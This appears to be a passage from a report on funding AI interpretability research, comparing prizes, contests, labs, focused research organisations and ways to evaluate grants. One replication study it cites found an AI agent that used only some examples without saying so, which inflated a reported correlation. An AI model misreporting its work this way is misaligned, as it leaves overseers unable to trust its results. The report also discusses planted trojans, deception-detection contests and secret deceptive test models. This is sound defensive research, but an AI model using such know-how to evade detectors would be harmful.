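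It is harder to tell whether the prizes led to more invention, because the society may have favoured fields that were already advancing. From 1856 to 1872, however, it rotated prizes among three groups of machinery on a schedule it had set in advance. In those years, an additional medal raised the number of patents in a category by 8%, and the number that inventors later paid £50 to renew by 18%. Doubling the prize money raised patents by less than 1%. These results need caution because the rotation lasted fewer than six cycles, and the prizes had no detectable effect on patents over the whole century.

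A prize can also draw people away from other useful work. Brunt and colleagues found that inventors were no more likely to switch to a category when it had a prize, and concluded in 2011 that switching could not explain the extra patents. In the published version, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) say that switching explains part of the increase. Interpretability funders often want people to switch, but whether that is good depends on what those people were doing before. ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had changed their priorities to work on its puzzles, although nobody won its grand prize that year.

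Evidence from another British society is less encouraging. *Prestige and Profit* examines several thousand prizes that the Royal Society of Arts offered between 1750 and 1850. Inventors of commercially valuable items usually took out patents and ignored the prizes. The society at first refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors had to choose between a patent and a prize, whereas the agricultural society let them have both. A prize that requires open-source code forces a similar choice. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, might reasonably keep its best method out of such a contest.

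### Whether more rivals help

Open entry gives more people a chance to find the answer, but it also lowers each person's chance of winning and could make them try less hard. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured both effects on TopCoder, a platform where programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems. TopCoder split entrants into groups of up to 20, and they competed mainly within their group. Some people signed up but never appeared, so groups with the same problem varied in size, nearly always between 15 and 20. The study covers 645 problems and 9,661 of these small contests, and adjusts for the skill of each group's members.

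The table shows how many points each additional rival added or removed. The average score was 283.

| Problems | Average score | Best score in the group |
|---|---|---|
| All | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| Those using one area of knowledge | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Those combining several areas | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Problems in a single area usually had a standard solution, and adding rivals made even the best answer worse. Problems that combined areas, such as geometry and graph theory, had no obvious method. The favourite was less likely to win these, and the best answer seemed to improve with more rivals. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that sponsors should encourage open entry only for highly uncertain problems. The improvement is less certain than their advice suggests, because the study's standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly −2 to +6 points. The evidence that the two kinds of problem differ is stronger.

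Interpretability problems rarely have a standard solution, so this evidence favours open entry. But an interpretability team might risk several months of work, compared with 75 minutes for a TopCoder entrant, and would think harder about its odds before starting. More rivals could therefore discourage interpretability teams more than they discouraged programmers. However, *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, a theoretical paper that corrects earlier work, shows that some highly skilled entrants may work harder as a contest grows, because they expect their best rival to be stronger.

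### What happens to a topic after a prize

A prize for past work may help a field by attracting people to it. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 prizes and 11,539 topics on which the winners had published at least ten papers. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same rate in the ten years before the prize. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were producing 40% more papers a year than the matched topics, attracting 37% more new researchers, and had 47% more of their discipline's most-cited scientists.

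Jin and colleagues don't claim that the prizes caused this growth. Expert juries may instead recognise that a topic is about to grow before publication records show it. Extra funding is a less likely explanation, at least in biomedicine, because NIH grants to prizewinning topics stayed roughly level after the prize. Topics grew most when the prize was for recent work, and somewhat more when it was specific to one discipline. Whether the prize included money made much less difference, so a respected but inexpensive award might attract nearly as many people as one with a large cash prize.

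Attracting people to a topic is useful only if the topic is worth working on, and a jury in early 2024 might well have made the mistake of honouring sparse autoencoders. A jury could avoid such mistakes by waiting until a method has beaten simpler ones on practical tasks, but prizes for older work seem to attract fewer people.

### Contests in interpretability

Martian, an interpretability company, announced a $1 million prize around the time of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in late 2025, according to Particle News (2025). Martian offered money for promising proposals as well as finished work, so the prize is partly a grant scheme. It asked for progress on four weaknesses of current research: explanations that don't generalise, tools that engineers don't use, findings that cover only narrow tasks, and methods that become too expensive on large models.

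The prize focuses on models that write code, because people can run a program and check whether it works. Martian favours tests in which researchers already know the true mechanism, and it wants new methods to compete with simple ones such as linear probes and prompting. These are good criteria, but Martian's call sets no pass mark. The judges have to estimate how much progress each paper could make, which grant reviewers also find difficult. Martian does not appear to have announced any winners as of early December 2026.

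Casper and his colleagues ran a much cheaper contest with a definite answer. They planted four secret trojans in an image classifier, flaws that each made the model give a wrong answer when a picture contained a particular feature. Entrants could use any method to identify the features. The organisers offered $1,000 per trojan, divided among everyone who identified it, and shared authorship of the final report. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists five successful entries, of which two found all four trojans, two found three and one found one. Under those rules, each team with a perfect score would have earned between about $1,100 and $1,200. Recognition was probably a larger reward than the money, as it was for the makers of farm machinery.

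This contest was easier than a real audit because the entrants knew there were exactly four flaws to find. Planted flaws can still be a useful test, as DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge showed on a far larger scale. According to CyberScoop, the AI systems of seven teams found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about. The winning team received $4 million. An interpretability contest could likewise score teams on planted flaws and pay a bonus for any real flaw they find in the same model.

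Schmidt Sciences planned a contest closer to what a safety funder needs. Its *AI Interpretability* describes red teams competing against blue teams, which would have to detect deception by language models without knowing in advance what form it took. Anthropic had used a similar blind design to test auditing methods with four teams. Schmidt's design rewards detectors that work on unfamiliar forms of deception, and entrants can't prepare by learning the quirks of a published dataset.

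Schmidt Sciences has since funded Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition that is probably the planned contest under a new name. Two research groups, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric, led it. EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, competed against 18 other teams for four weeks, using some detectors that read a model's internals and others that did not. The test covered three families of models with 27 billion to 120 billion weights, far larger than the Gemma models on which researchers compared sparse autoencoders with probes. The most useful result for a funder would be the gap in scores between the best detector of each kind, because it would show whether access to a model's internals is worth paying for. Schmidt Sciences could also enter its pilot grantees' detectors in a later round and use their scores to decide whether to make a larger investment.

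Another 2026 contest lowers the cost of entry by supplying computing power. Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, which uses AI systems built for a mathematics competition, offers teams up to 128 Nvidia H200 processors based on a one-page proposal. It also ranks methods separately on models with fewer than 10 billion weights, so teams training sparse autoencoders can compete. For each mathematics problem, an entry must judge whether a model reached its answer by sound reasoning or relied on a misleading pattern. The organisers keep the test problems secret and run the entries without internet access.

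An entry might still do well on that test by learning to recognise the more reliable models, without detecting anything about how they reason, because the practice data covers every type of model in the final test. The organisers could check for this by adding models that no entrant has seen. Entries closed on October 25, 2026, with a workshop planned for December 11.

Good tests are expensive to run. The agricultural society's trials cost about £2,000 a year by 1878, and Brunt and colleagues cite the expense as a major reason the society later held fewer competitions. An interpretability funder would have to pay people to build deceptive models, keep them secret and replace them after each round, because entrants can study a test once they have seen it. A foundation that puts its whole budget into the prize may be unable to test the entries properly.

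## Dedicated nonprofit laboratories and shared infrastructure

Someone has to build deceptive models for a contest, keep them secret and replace them after each round. This work is ongoing and produces few papers, so it suits a permanent team better than a doctoral student on a two-year grant. A funder can pay for such a team by supporting a whole laboratory, as Coefficient Giving did with Resolution, or it can pay for a facility that many groups share.

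### What a standing team adds

Suppose a project grant pays for a university group to write the first version of some software for reading the activations of open-weight models, and a paper about it. When a company releases a model with a different design, somebody has to adapt the software, but the student who wrote it may have graduated. A dedicated laboratory can employ an engineer to keep it working. It can also have a mathematician and a specialist in large training runs work together on one problem for years, whereas separate grants would give each of them a reason to write their own papers. And it can move computing power between projects as results come in.

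The drawback of a dedicated laboratory is that one director makes choices that a grant system would spread among many researchers. Pierre Azoulay, who led the HHMI study, argued in *Science* in 2026 against relying on such institutes. According to the summary of his essay in Pacheco-Torgal's *The $1.5 Billion Fairy Tale* (2026), institutes with block funding don't abolish bureaucracy and may create new hierarchies, while grants let scientists move and seek money from several funders. Pacheco-Torgal adds that a scientist stuck under a bad director can take a grant elsewhere. Interpretability researchers can change employers fairly easily, but they would leave the laboratory's tools and machines behind. And because the field has so few laboratories, a director who backs the wrong method could waste a large share of the money.

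### Institutes, focused organisations and shared facilities

An open-ended institute hires people around a broad subject and lets them choose their projects. The usual model is Janelia, a research campus that HHMI opened in Virginia in 2006. HHMI pays for its research groups and specialist support staff, so group leaders don't spend time applying for grants. Janelia's scientists improved the proteins that light up when a neuron is active, which neuroscientists now use widely, and helped map the wiring of a fruit fly's brain. These results are impressive, but as with HHMI's investigator awards, they may partly reflect which scientists HHMI chose.

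A focused research organisation (FRO) has one technical goal and an end date. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed the idea in 2020, and Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded the nonprofit Convergent Research a year later to launch FROs. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of 10 to 30 full-time staff that spends $20 million to $50 million over three to seven years. The team builds a tool or dataset for a whole field, then passes it to a permanent owner, such as a foundation, a public body or a company.

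A shared facility serves researchers whom it doesn't employ. The Center for AI Safety's free computing cluster is one example.

In *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, a December 2025 interview published by the Federation of American Scientists, Marblestone advises founders to say exactly what they will build. He thinks a project probably doesn't need a focused research organization (FRO) if an existing institution could do it with more money, or if it is too broad. A project to "understand how language models reason" is too broad, but a public collection of 200 models with hidden faults and a record of each fault's cause might qualify.

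That collection would also stay useful if researchers changed their methods, which matters because the field moves fast. By about early 2025, simpler methods were beating sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. If a foundation had committed $30 million in early 2024 to a five-year FRO to catalogue the features of every major open-weight model with sparse autoencoders, the FRO would still have had four years and most of its money left.

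### The NIH's own laboratories against outside grants

The closest large comparison between standing laboratories and separate grants comes from the NIH, which spent about $5 billion on its own laboratories in fiscal 2022 and $39 billion on outside research. Its senior in-house scientists have their work reviewed by outside boards, usually every four years, instead of applying for grants. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,594 grants to the NIH's own laboratories and 97,054 to outside institutions from 2009 to 2019. It links these to 621,138 papers and calculates what the NIH paid for each unit of output.

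Before any adjustment, outside grants cost less per paper and per citation, though the gap was smaller for citations in clinical articles. After Zheng and colleagues adjusted for each project's topic and length and the lead scientist's earlier record, outside grants still produced more papers and citations per dollar, but in-house projects produced more research that clinical articles later cited.

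To check this, they estimated each project's probability of being in-house, much as Azoulay and colleagues did for HHMI appointments. The pattern held when they compared each in-house project with the outside project that started in the same year and had the closest probability, and again when they used the four closest.

Matching balances only the characteristics that Zheng and colleagues measured, though they write that it accounts for possible hidden differences. The NIH can hire scientists whose interests fit its goals, and the data don't measure that fit. The NIH also has its own research hospital, so its scientists may work closer to doctors. Zheng and colleagues tested another explanation, that in-house work more often involves human subjects, but found that long in-house projects involved them less often.

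The comparison is also difficult because universities pay part of the cost of outside research. When Zheng and colleagues raised the overheads on outside grants by 30% to allow for this, the advantage of outside grants on papers and citations shrank but remained, and the in-house advantage on clinical citations grew. The adjustment omits what universities spend on setting up new laboratories. On the other hand, many more graduate students are trained through outside grants, and none of the output measures include this training.

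The clinical result also depends mainly on the earlier projects. Clinical citations take about seven years to accumulate, and the data end in 2020, so a project that began in 2016 had little time to receive any.

In-house research did best on the measure closest to the NIH's own purpose. So if a foundation cares more about whether companies adopt a lie detector than about how many papers it inspires, it has some reason to support a laboratory with that mission. But universities contribute differently in interpretability, where they may help pay for doctoral students but rarely have enough computing power to study the largest models. The NIH's laboratories also resemble open-ended institutes much more than FROs, so the study can't show whether a fixed goal and an end date would help.

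### What focused research organisations have produced

Nobody has published a controlled comparison of FROs with other ways of spending the same money. The best available evidence is a list of results from the people who run FROs. Convergent had launched ten FROs in the United States by April 2026. The table shows what five of them set out to do and what Marblestone and colleagues reported about them in autumn 2025.

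| Organisation | Goal | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel Squared Technology Institute | Make it 100 times cheaper to measure the proteins in single cells, and more accurate | Over 27 times as many samples in one analysis |
| E11 Bio | Cut the cost of mapping brain wiring a hundredfold | New methods for reconstructing neural circuits |
| EvE Bio | Map how existing drugs act on the body's proteins | The largest public dataset of its kind |
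| Lean FRO | Build software for checking mathematical proofs | Software that helped Google DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad |
| Dragonfly | Map faint ordinary matter and dark matter with a new telescope | First light on a prototype |

These outputs are useful, but supporters' accounts can overstate them. Marblestone and colleagues describe the 27-fold gain as an increase in the number of samples that scientists can analyse in parallel. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* describes it as a 27-fold fall in cost. Analysing more samples at once should reduce the cost of each, but not necessarily by the same factor.

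The list is also weak evidence of counterfactual returns. Lean is the strongest case, because mathematicians and AI companies both rely on it. But its development began at Microsoft in 2013, a decade before the FRO existed, so the FRO deserves credit only for what it added. Rodriques himself calls the FRO model "still an experiment".

A better test is possible in Britain. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of risky research, and Convergent received nearly 100 applications when they asked for FRO ideas. Five founding teams joined a six-month residency. According to ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026), two FROs launched in April, one with £7 million to monitor ecosystems and the other with £14 million to image living brains. In a few years, ARIA could ask the other applicants whether they had built their tools anyway. The sample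 would be too small for statistics, but the answers would be better evidence of what the money changed than another list of successes.

### The NSF's X-Labs

The US government is now trying independent laboratories on a much larger scale, though none of the five topics it has announced is about interpretability. In December 2025 the NSF announced a plan called Tech Labs, worth up to $1 billion. The American Institute of Physics reported that the agency expected to select teams in the first half of 2026. Instead, NSF invited its first proposals in May 2026, on scientific instruments and quantum systems. It also renamed the plan X-Labs and raised the figure to $1.5 billion over ten years. In September it announced three more topics: biology, the physical limits of computation, and AI for physical systems.

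X-Labs has produced no research yet. In early December, NSF's X-Labs page named no winning teams. For the quantum topic, NSF scheduled a nine-month trial phase to begin in December 2026. In July 2027 it will start deciding which teams continue, and those teams will have two to three years of funding from September. Evidence on whether the scheme works is therefore unlikely before 2028.

The name comes from *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*, a proposal by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP). It called for 25 laboratories, some doing basic science and others building specific tools, each receiving $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years. The NSF's $1.5 billion would pay for about 21 laboratories at the lower rate, or four at the higher one.

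An interpretability funder could copy the trial phase without waiting for results. Seven months is long enough to find out whether a team can work together and build a prototype, and short enough that the goal will probably still matter. But people have to leave their jobs for a project that may end within a year. A funder that wants experienced staff from companies might have to promise them a year's salary even if the laboratory doesn't continue.

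### Nonprofit laboratories in interpretability

Interpretability already has several nonprofit laboratories, and project grants are poorly suited to some of their most useful work. EleutherAI, for example, trained Pythia, a family of 16 language models, on public data and released 154 saved versions of each from different points in training. Researchers can use them to see when a behaviour first appears and which documents the model had been trained on by then. Tracing behaviour to training data depends on this kind of openness. Paulo and Belrose, who showed how unstable autoencoder features are, also worked at EleutherAI.

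Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how models develop during training, an approach few other groups pursue. It doesn't rely on the linear representation hypothesis, so it could still work if probes and sparse autoencoders fail. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $276,000 for Timaeus in 2025. This was only part of Timaeus's income, but a funder can help sustain an unusual research program with an amount that small.

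Transluce, founded in 2024, builds public tools for studying AI systems. One uses language models to describe what individual neurons respond to. Another, Docent, helps people search long records of what AI agents did and doesn't need access to a model's internals. FAR.AI works on AI safety more broadly and runs workshops and a shared office in Berkeley. Its interpretability researchers have studied how a small network plans its moves in the puzzle game Sokoban.

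Funders can't easily compare what these laboratories achieve per dollar. US nonprofits have to file public tax returns, but the returns appear long after the year they cover and don't separate interpretability from other work. A funder that supports several laboratories could ask each for the same simple account of spending on salaries, computing and administration.

### What companies can do instead

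Company laboratories have private models, the data used to train them and the power to act on their findings. Companies also give away some of their tools, such as Anthropic's circuit-tracing library. Before paying a nonprofit to build a similar tool, a funder should ask whether a company is likely to release one within a year.

Nonprofits are better placed to do work that a company has little reason to do or publish. They can test several companies' models in the same way and report that all of them failed. They can also keep a set of models with hidden faults for outside auditors to practise on. Company researchers sometimes publish awkward results, as Google DeepMind's did on sparse autoencoders, but outsiders can't know which results they kept private.

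Goodfire can hire engineers with its investors' money and offer them shares, and its paying customers give it a reason to keep its software working. However, Marblestone and colleagues argue that venture capital gives companies little reward for making research tools that anyone can use. Goodfire would have trouble selling a public test that shows its own product doesn't work, so a foundation that wants such a test will probably have to pay for it. A foundation that only wants better software for steering models could buy Goodfire's product for its grantees instead of funding a new laboratory.

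### Sharing large models

The National Deep Inference Fabric is a shared facility built for interpretability research. The NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million for it in 2024. The facility keeps large open-weight models running on its own machines. Researchers write experiments on their laptops, send them to the facility to run, and get the results back. An experiment might change certain activations halfway through a model.

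A rough calculation shows how much such sharing can save. A model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. That would fill the memory of ten H100 processors and leave no room to run the model, so in practice it would need two machines with eight processors each. At the $4 an hour per processor that Ameisen and colleagues assumed, running both machines all year costs about $561,000, or about $28,000 per group if 20 groups share them.

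A group could instead rent the same machines alone for $64 an hour, so $28,000 would buy 438 hours. Sharing is cheaper only for groups that would use the model for longer than that. If 20 groups each needed the machines to themselves for 438 hours, they would fill the entire year and sharing would save nothing. Sharing saves money by using idle time. A group that rents machines alone pays for them even while its researchers read results and correct their code, but a shared model can run another group's experiment during that time.

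This makes a shared facility most valuable to people who run many short experiments, such as students testing ideas. A group that wants to train its own sparse autoencoders for weeks benefits less, and may be better off with a cluster like the Center for AI Safety's. Neither gives outsiders access to a company's private models. A facility also has to choose which models to keep running, so a few administrators can affect what a large part of the field studies.

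### Costs, staff and closing down

Fixed costs make a laboratory vulnerable to the loss of a donor. Suppose a laboratory has a budget of $5 million and spends $2 million of it on rent, administration and a long computing contract. If a donor withdraws $1 million, the laboratory's income falls by 20%, but its research spending has to fall by 33%, from $3 million to $2 million.

Finding a replacement donor can be very hard. The founder of Artemis, a planned $35 million FRO for developing better animal models of disease, closed it in December 2025. Writing as alexaraki in *What I did wrong with Artemis*, the founder estimates that fewer than ten people in the world have enough money, are giving it away now and want to understand a given scientific field. AI safety has more willing donors than most fields, but Coefficient Giving is so much larger than the others that few could replace it. Marblestone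 and colleagues advise FROs to raise as much of their budget as possible at the start, preferably from several funders, because raising money midway is harder and distracts the team.

Salaries are a bigger problem for an interpretability FRO than for most others. An FRO with 20 staff and $20 million for five years has $200,000 per person per year to cover pay, computing and overheads. With $50 million, it has $500,000. The lowest base salary in Anthropic's June 2026 advertisement is $350,000. Marblestone and colleagues say that recruitment hasn't been an obstacle overall, but that FROs struggle to compete with technology companies for some senior, highly paid posts. Most research posts in an interpretability laboratory would be of this kind.

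Departures also hurt a small team more than a large one. If each of three leaders has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all three remain after three years is only 13%. A funder can limit the damage by requiring that at least two people understand each major tool and that the laboratory publish its code as it goes. Rodriques wants FROs to publish early so that outside criticism can help them find their mistakes.

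Running a laboratory also takes a senior researcher away from research and supervising students. Marblestone and colleagues found that some founders struggled to make quick decisions and manage a growing team, skills that scientists seldom learn in graduate school. They now recommend executive coaches and early hires with industry experience. Convergent also sits on its FROs' boards and handles some personnel work centrally. Several small interpretability laboratories could similarly share an administrator, which would free some of their leaders' time.

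Closing a laboratory is hard even when the case is clear. The founder of Artemis was convinced by October that it wouldn't work but took another month or two to accept it, and that founder was only one person with a project that had not found a funder. A director with 20 employees and a five-year lease has much more reason to hope that next year will be better, and a funder who has praised the laboratory in public may not want to admit a mistake.

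The original FRO proposal deals with this by setting an end date. After an initial five years of funding, the FRO closes or moves to a new owner. Marblestone and colleagues add points when the team must decide whether the project's premise still holds. They first tried detailed milestones like DARPA's, but found nobody could predict the right ones years in advance. They now keep the final goal fixed and revise the short-term targets several times a year. This flexibility suits interpretability but also lets a failing team keep changing its targets, so someone outside the laboratory should have the power to stop the project. HHMI's two years of wind-down money would be expensive for a whole laboratory, but six months of pay would make it easier for everyone involved to decide honestly whether to stop.

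Someone also has to look after what the laboratory leaves behind when it closes. Artemis's founder still hopes that another person will take over the project. An interpretability laboratory could pass its software to a university or to the National Deep Inference Fabric, but secret test models need more care. If a departing employee publishes them, developers can train their detectors on them, which makes the test worthless. The funder should therefore agree on who will inherit the models before the laboratory builds the first one.

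## Measuring what the money achieved

When a grant ends or a laboratory closes, the funder can list the papers, software and test models it paid for. The list doesn't show how much the money added, because good researchers tend to win grants and would have done good work anyway. Suppose the groups a foundation funded produced six useful results each, and the groups it rejected produced four each. The difference is two results, but if the funded groups would have produced 5.5 each without the money, each grant added only half a result.

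Nobody can observe what a funded group would have done without its grant, so researchers have compared funded groups with applicants who just missed the funding cutoff, scientists with similar records, and people who lost a random draw.

### Narrow winners and narrow losers

NIH panels rate proposals just above and just below the payline nearly the same, so a large difference in what those applicants later achieve probably comes from the money. In 2011, Jacob and Lefgren applied this reasoning to NIH grants and found that a grant led to only about one extra publication over the next five years.

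That estimate may be too low, because some of the rejected applicants probably found money elsewhere. Suppose a grant lets a scientist write three extra papers, but two in three applicants who narrowly missed out get an equivalent grant from another funder. Those who missed out then write two extra papers on average, and the comparison shows a gain of one. One paper is the correct answer if the NIH wants to know how much its grant changed that scientist's output. But the other funders then have less money for other scientists, so the effect on science as a whole may be closer to three. In interpretability, a rejected applicant might join a company and do the same research without publishing it. The comparison would then make the grant look more valuable than it was.

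A later study compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won an NIH R01 grant between 1990 and 2005 with 623 who narrowly missed one. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. Missing out raised a scientist's chance of disappearing from the NIH system by about 13 percentage points. But the losers who stayed published about as many papers as the winners over ten years. In the first five years, 16.1% of the losers' papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners'. The researchers concluded that an early setback seems to improve the work of those who persevere.

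Another possibility is that the weaker losers gave up, which would raise the average of those who remained. To test this, the researchers removed the winners with the fewest highly cited papers until the same share of each group remained, and the losers were still ahead. But this check can fail. In the made-up example below, funding has no effect. Each group starts with 50 strong scientists, who average 30 citations per paper, and 50 weak ones, who average 10. Winners leave for reasons unrelated to their results, and losers leave only if their work is going badly.

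| Stage | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|
| People who leave | 10 strong, 10 weak | 30 weak |
| People who remain | 40 strong, 40 weak | 50 strong, 20 weak |
| Average citations per paper | 20.0 | 24.3 |
| Average after removing 10 weak winners | 21.4 | 24.3 |

The losers look better even after the correction, although their setback taught them nothing.

The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) found evidence of this kind of selection when it analyzed more than 100,000 applications to 14 schemes run by six funders (*Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*). Near the payline, rejected applicants who applied again had higher citation rates than funded applicants who did. But when the analysis included people who never reapplied, the two groups had similar citation rates after the first decision. If rejection had made people better scientists, some of the improvement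 should have appeared among rejected applicants as a whole. Selection is therefore the more likely explanation, though the RoRI data can't prove that it explains the earlier NIH result.

RoRI also found that early funding leads to more funding. Of the applicants who won an early-career grant, 26% won a later grant, compared with 15% of those who lost. Among applicants near the payline, the figures were 20% for winners and 18% for losers, so most of the larger gap probably reflects differences between the applicants. The remaining gap came mainly from winners applying more often, with little sign that reviewers favoured them. Vincent Traag, who led the study, suggests that funders tell applicants who narrowly lost how close they came and encourage them to try again.

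An interpretability funder that tracks only the people who reapply would make the mistake in the table. It should follow every applicant, including those who leave for companies, and allow for changes in the field. A reviewer of RoRI's paper, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, pointed out that its statistical model appears to leave out the emergence of new fields and funders' shifts towards them. A rejected applicant who moved into interpretability in 2022 might have gained many citations because the field grew.

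Comparisons near the payline also use very little of the data. In RoRI's main comparison, only 1,699 of the 40,369 early-career applicants (about 4%) were close enough to the payline. The same share of the Alignment Project's 800 applications would be about 34. Even a reliable result would apply only to borderline applicants, and the best applicants might gain much more or much less from a grant. Funders that rely on program officers often have no scores or payline, so they can't use this method.

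### Similar scientists and chains of citations

Matching lets researchers study winners who were far from a payline. The comparison of HHMI investigators with prize winners used matching, and its weakness was that HHMI's jury knew things about the candidates that weren't in the data.

The method is more convincing when funders rarely select for the outcome. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compares scientists who won US energy grants with matched scientists who did not, and measures how closely each person's publications resemble the topic of the grant. After the award, the funded scientists moved towards that topic more than the others did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, which tries to attract newcomers to clean energy, and smaller for the NSF's general calls.

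This is encouraging for a foundation that wants statisticians or neuroscientists to take up interpretability. However, someone who applies for a grant on a new topic has usually already decided to move, while a matched scientist with the same past papers may have had no such plan. Some of the movement would therefore have happened without the grant. A foundation could estimate how much by checking how many rejected applicants moved into the field anyway.

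Reviewers' scores can help with this problem, because they record some of what a panel knew about each applicant. Gush, Jaffe and colleagues (2015) used them in *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output* to study New Zealand's Marsden Fund. They compared the later output of funded and unfunded teams across 1,263 proposals that had reached the second round between 2003 and 2008, adjusting for the panels' evaluations. Te Pūnaha Matatini, the research centre where Jaffe was an investigator, reports that funded researchers later published more papers and received more citations. The adjustment works only if the scores capture everything that made a panel choose one team over another. If a panel funded a team partly because of something it discussed but didn't score, the estimated effect of the grant would include the effect of the team's own ability.

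Other researchers start from a useful product and trace it back to the grants behind it. Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) summarises a study by Azoulay, Clancy, Li and Sampat. They used old review scores to identify the grants that the NIH would probably have cut if its budget had been 40% smaller, then looked for those grants in the patents behind 557 drugs. The answer depends heavily on what counts as a link:

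| Link between a drug's patents and the grants at risk | Drugs |
|---|---|
| A patent cites such a grant directly | 14 |
| At least a quarter of a patent's citations are to research from such grants | 65 |
| A patent has any link to such a grant or its research | 286 |

These figures do not measure how many drugs exist only because of the funding, since another laboratory might have made the same discovery, and a patent can cite work that its inventors could have done without. But patents also omit much of the earlier science that made an invention possible. An interpretability funder could trace a company's monitoring tool back to its own grants in the same way, but only if the company published what research it had used.

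### New Zealand's random draw

A random draw solves the selection problem because only luck separates winners from losers. In New Zealand, researchers followed 88 applicants from the Health Research Council's draws for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the losers' rate (95% range 0.67 to 1.39) and received citations at 1.06 times the losers' rate (range 0.79 to 1.43).

These ranges make it unlikely that a grant doubled anyone's output. But they are compatible with both a 20% loss in citations and a 25% gain, which most funders would welcome. According to HERC, an Oxford health economics centre whose researchers took part in the trial, Philip Clarke called the results inconclusive and the trial an important proof of concept. The results don't contradict the Marsden study, because a modest benefit fits both.

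Adding applicants would not remove some of the New Zealand trial's limits. Applicants who lost the lottery could still get money elsewhere, and some medical projects take longer than 3.8 years to produce a cited paper. The trial also shows only how much a grant helped people whose proposals had passed screening. To learn whether lotteries choose better research than panels do, a funder would have to randomly assign applicants to a lottery or a panel and compare what each group produced.

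### How many grants a trial would need

Suppose several funders want to compare grants made by program officers with grants made by a panel, and judge them by citations. A few papers attract enormous numbers of citations, so statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the count. The number of grants needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s ÷ d)²

where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of citations and d is the logarithm of the gain that the funders want to detect. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If s is 1.2, a grant one standard deviation above the middle earns about 3.3 times as many citations as a typical one. For a 25% gain, d is 0.223 and n is about 454.

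The funders could run the trial with fewer grants by adjusting for how well cited each researcher was before the grant. If those earlier citations have a correlation of 0.7 with the results after the grant, the trial needs only 51% as many grants (1 − 0.7² = 0.51).

| True gain in citations | Grants per group | Grants per group after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,157 | 590 |
| 25% | 454 | 232 |
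| 50% | 137 | 70 |
| 100% | 47 | 24 |

The figure for a 15% gain is lower than the 2,800 calculated earlier for the NIH because taking logarithms reduces the influence of the most-cited grants. That makes a trial cheaper, but many interpretability funders care most about breakthroughs, and this test would probably miss the difference if one mechanism produced a single breakthrough and otherwise did the same as its rival.

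No public count of interpretability grants exists, but the field is clearly too small for most of these trials. The Alignment Project made 60 grants in its first round, across all of alignment research. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people work on pragmatic interpretability, the branch that Nanda's team recommends. Even if there were 60 and each held a separate grant, a trial that split them into two groups could reliably detect only gains of about 140% or more.

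Testing whether a grant helps at all is slightly easier, because applicants who lose a lottery form the second group at no extra cost. If the Alignment Project had drawn lots among all 101 proposals on its shortlist, the comparison with the 41 losers would have had just enough people to detect a doubling of output overall, but not in interpretability alone.

The British Academy is much closer to the numbers needed, with 244 small research grants made from over 1,200 applications in its 2025–26 round. In earlier rounds, about 60% of applicants passed the quality threshold and entered the draw. At that rate, two rounds would be enough to detect a 25% gain. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that three years was too short to collect data on grants lasting up to two years, so the trial now runs to 2028. It will still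 provide little evidence about a $500,000 interpretability grant, because these awards are worth at most £10,000 and go to the humanities and social sciences.

AI safety funders could pool their records, as the six funders in RoRI's study did. Each would need to keep its scores and the names of rejected applicants, and record the same few facts about later work as the others. Even so, it might take five years to collect records of enough grants, and by then the field would probably be using different methods.

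Funders can get a large sample much more easily by testing what grantees produce. A funder with only one lie detector to evaluate can still test it on thousands of conversations. These tests show whether the grant bought something that works, but not whether the grant was necessary, so the funder still has to ask whether anyone else would have built the detector.

### Whether results replicate

At a minimum, funders can ask that someone else be able to reproduce a result. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI evaluator that runs a project's code as well as reading its report. They checked 30 pieces of mechanistic interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had a coherence problem, such as a conclusion that the evidence didn't support.

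The 90% figure sounds worse than it is. It includes missing software packages and other faults an engineer could fix in an hour, and the evaluator counted an item as failed if it failed in any of three runs. AI agents also did most of the projects. But some failures were serious. One report gave a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit and the full model, while the replication found 0.72. The original agent had used only some of the examples without saying so.

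Three of the paper's authors checked the same projects by hand, taking an average of 2.2 hours per project. The AI evaluator found 67 of the 87 failures they found, and 51 more they had missed. A funder with 60 grants could therefore have people check one result from each in about 132 hours, or use an AI evaluator for a first pass.

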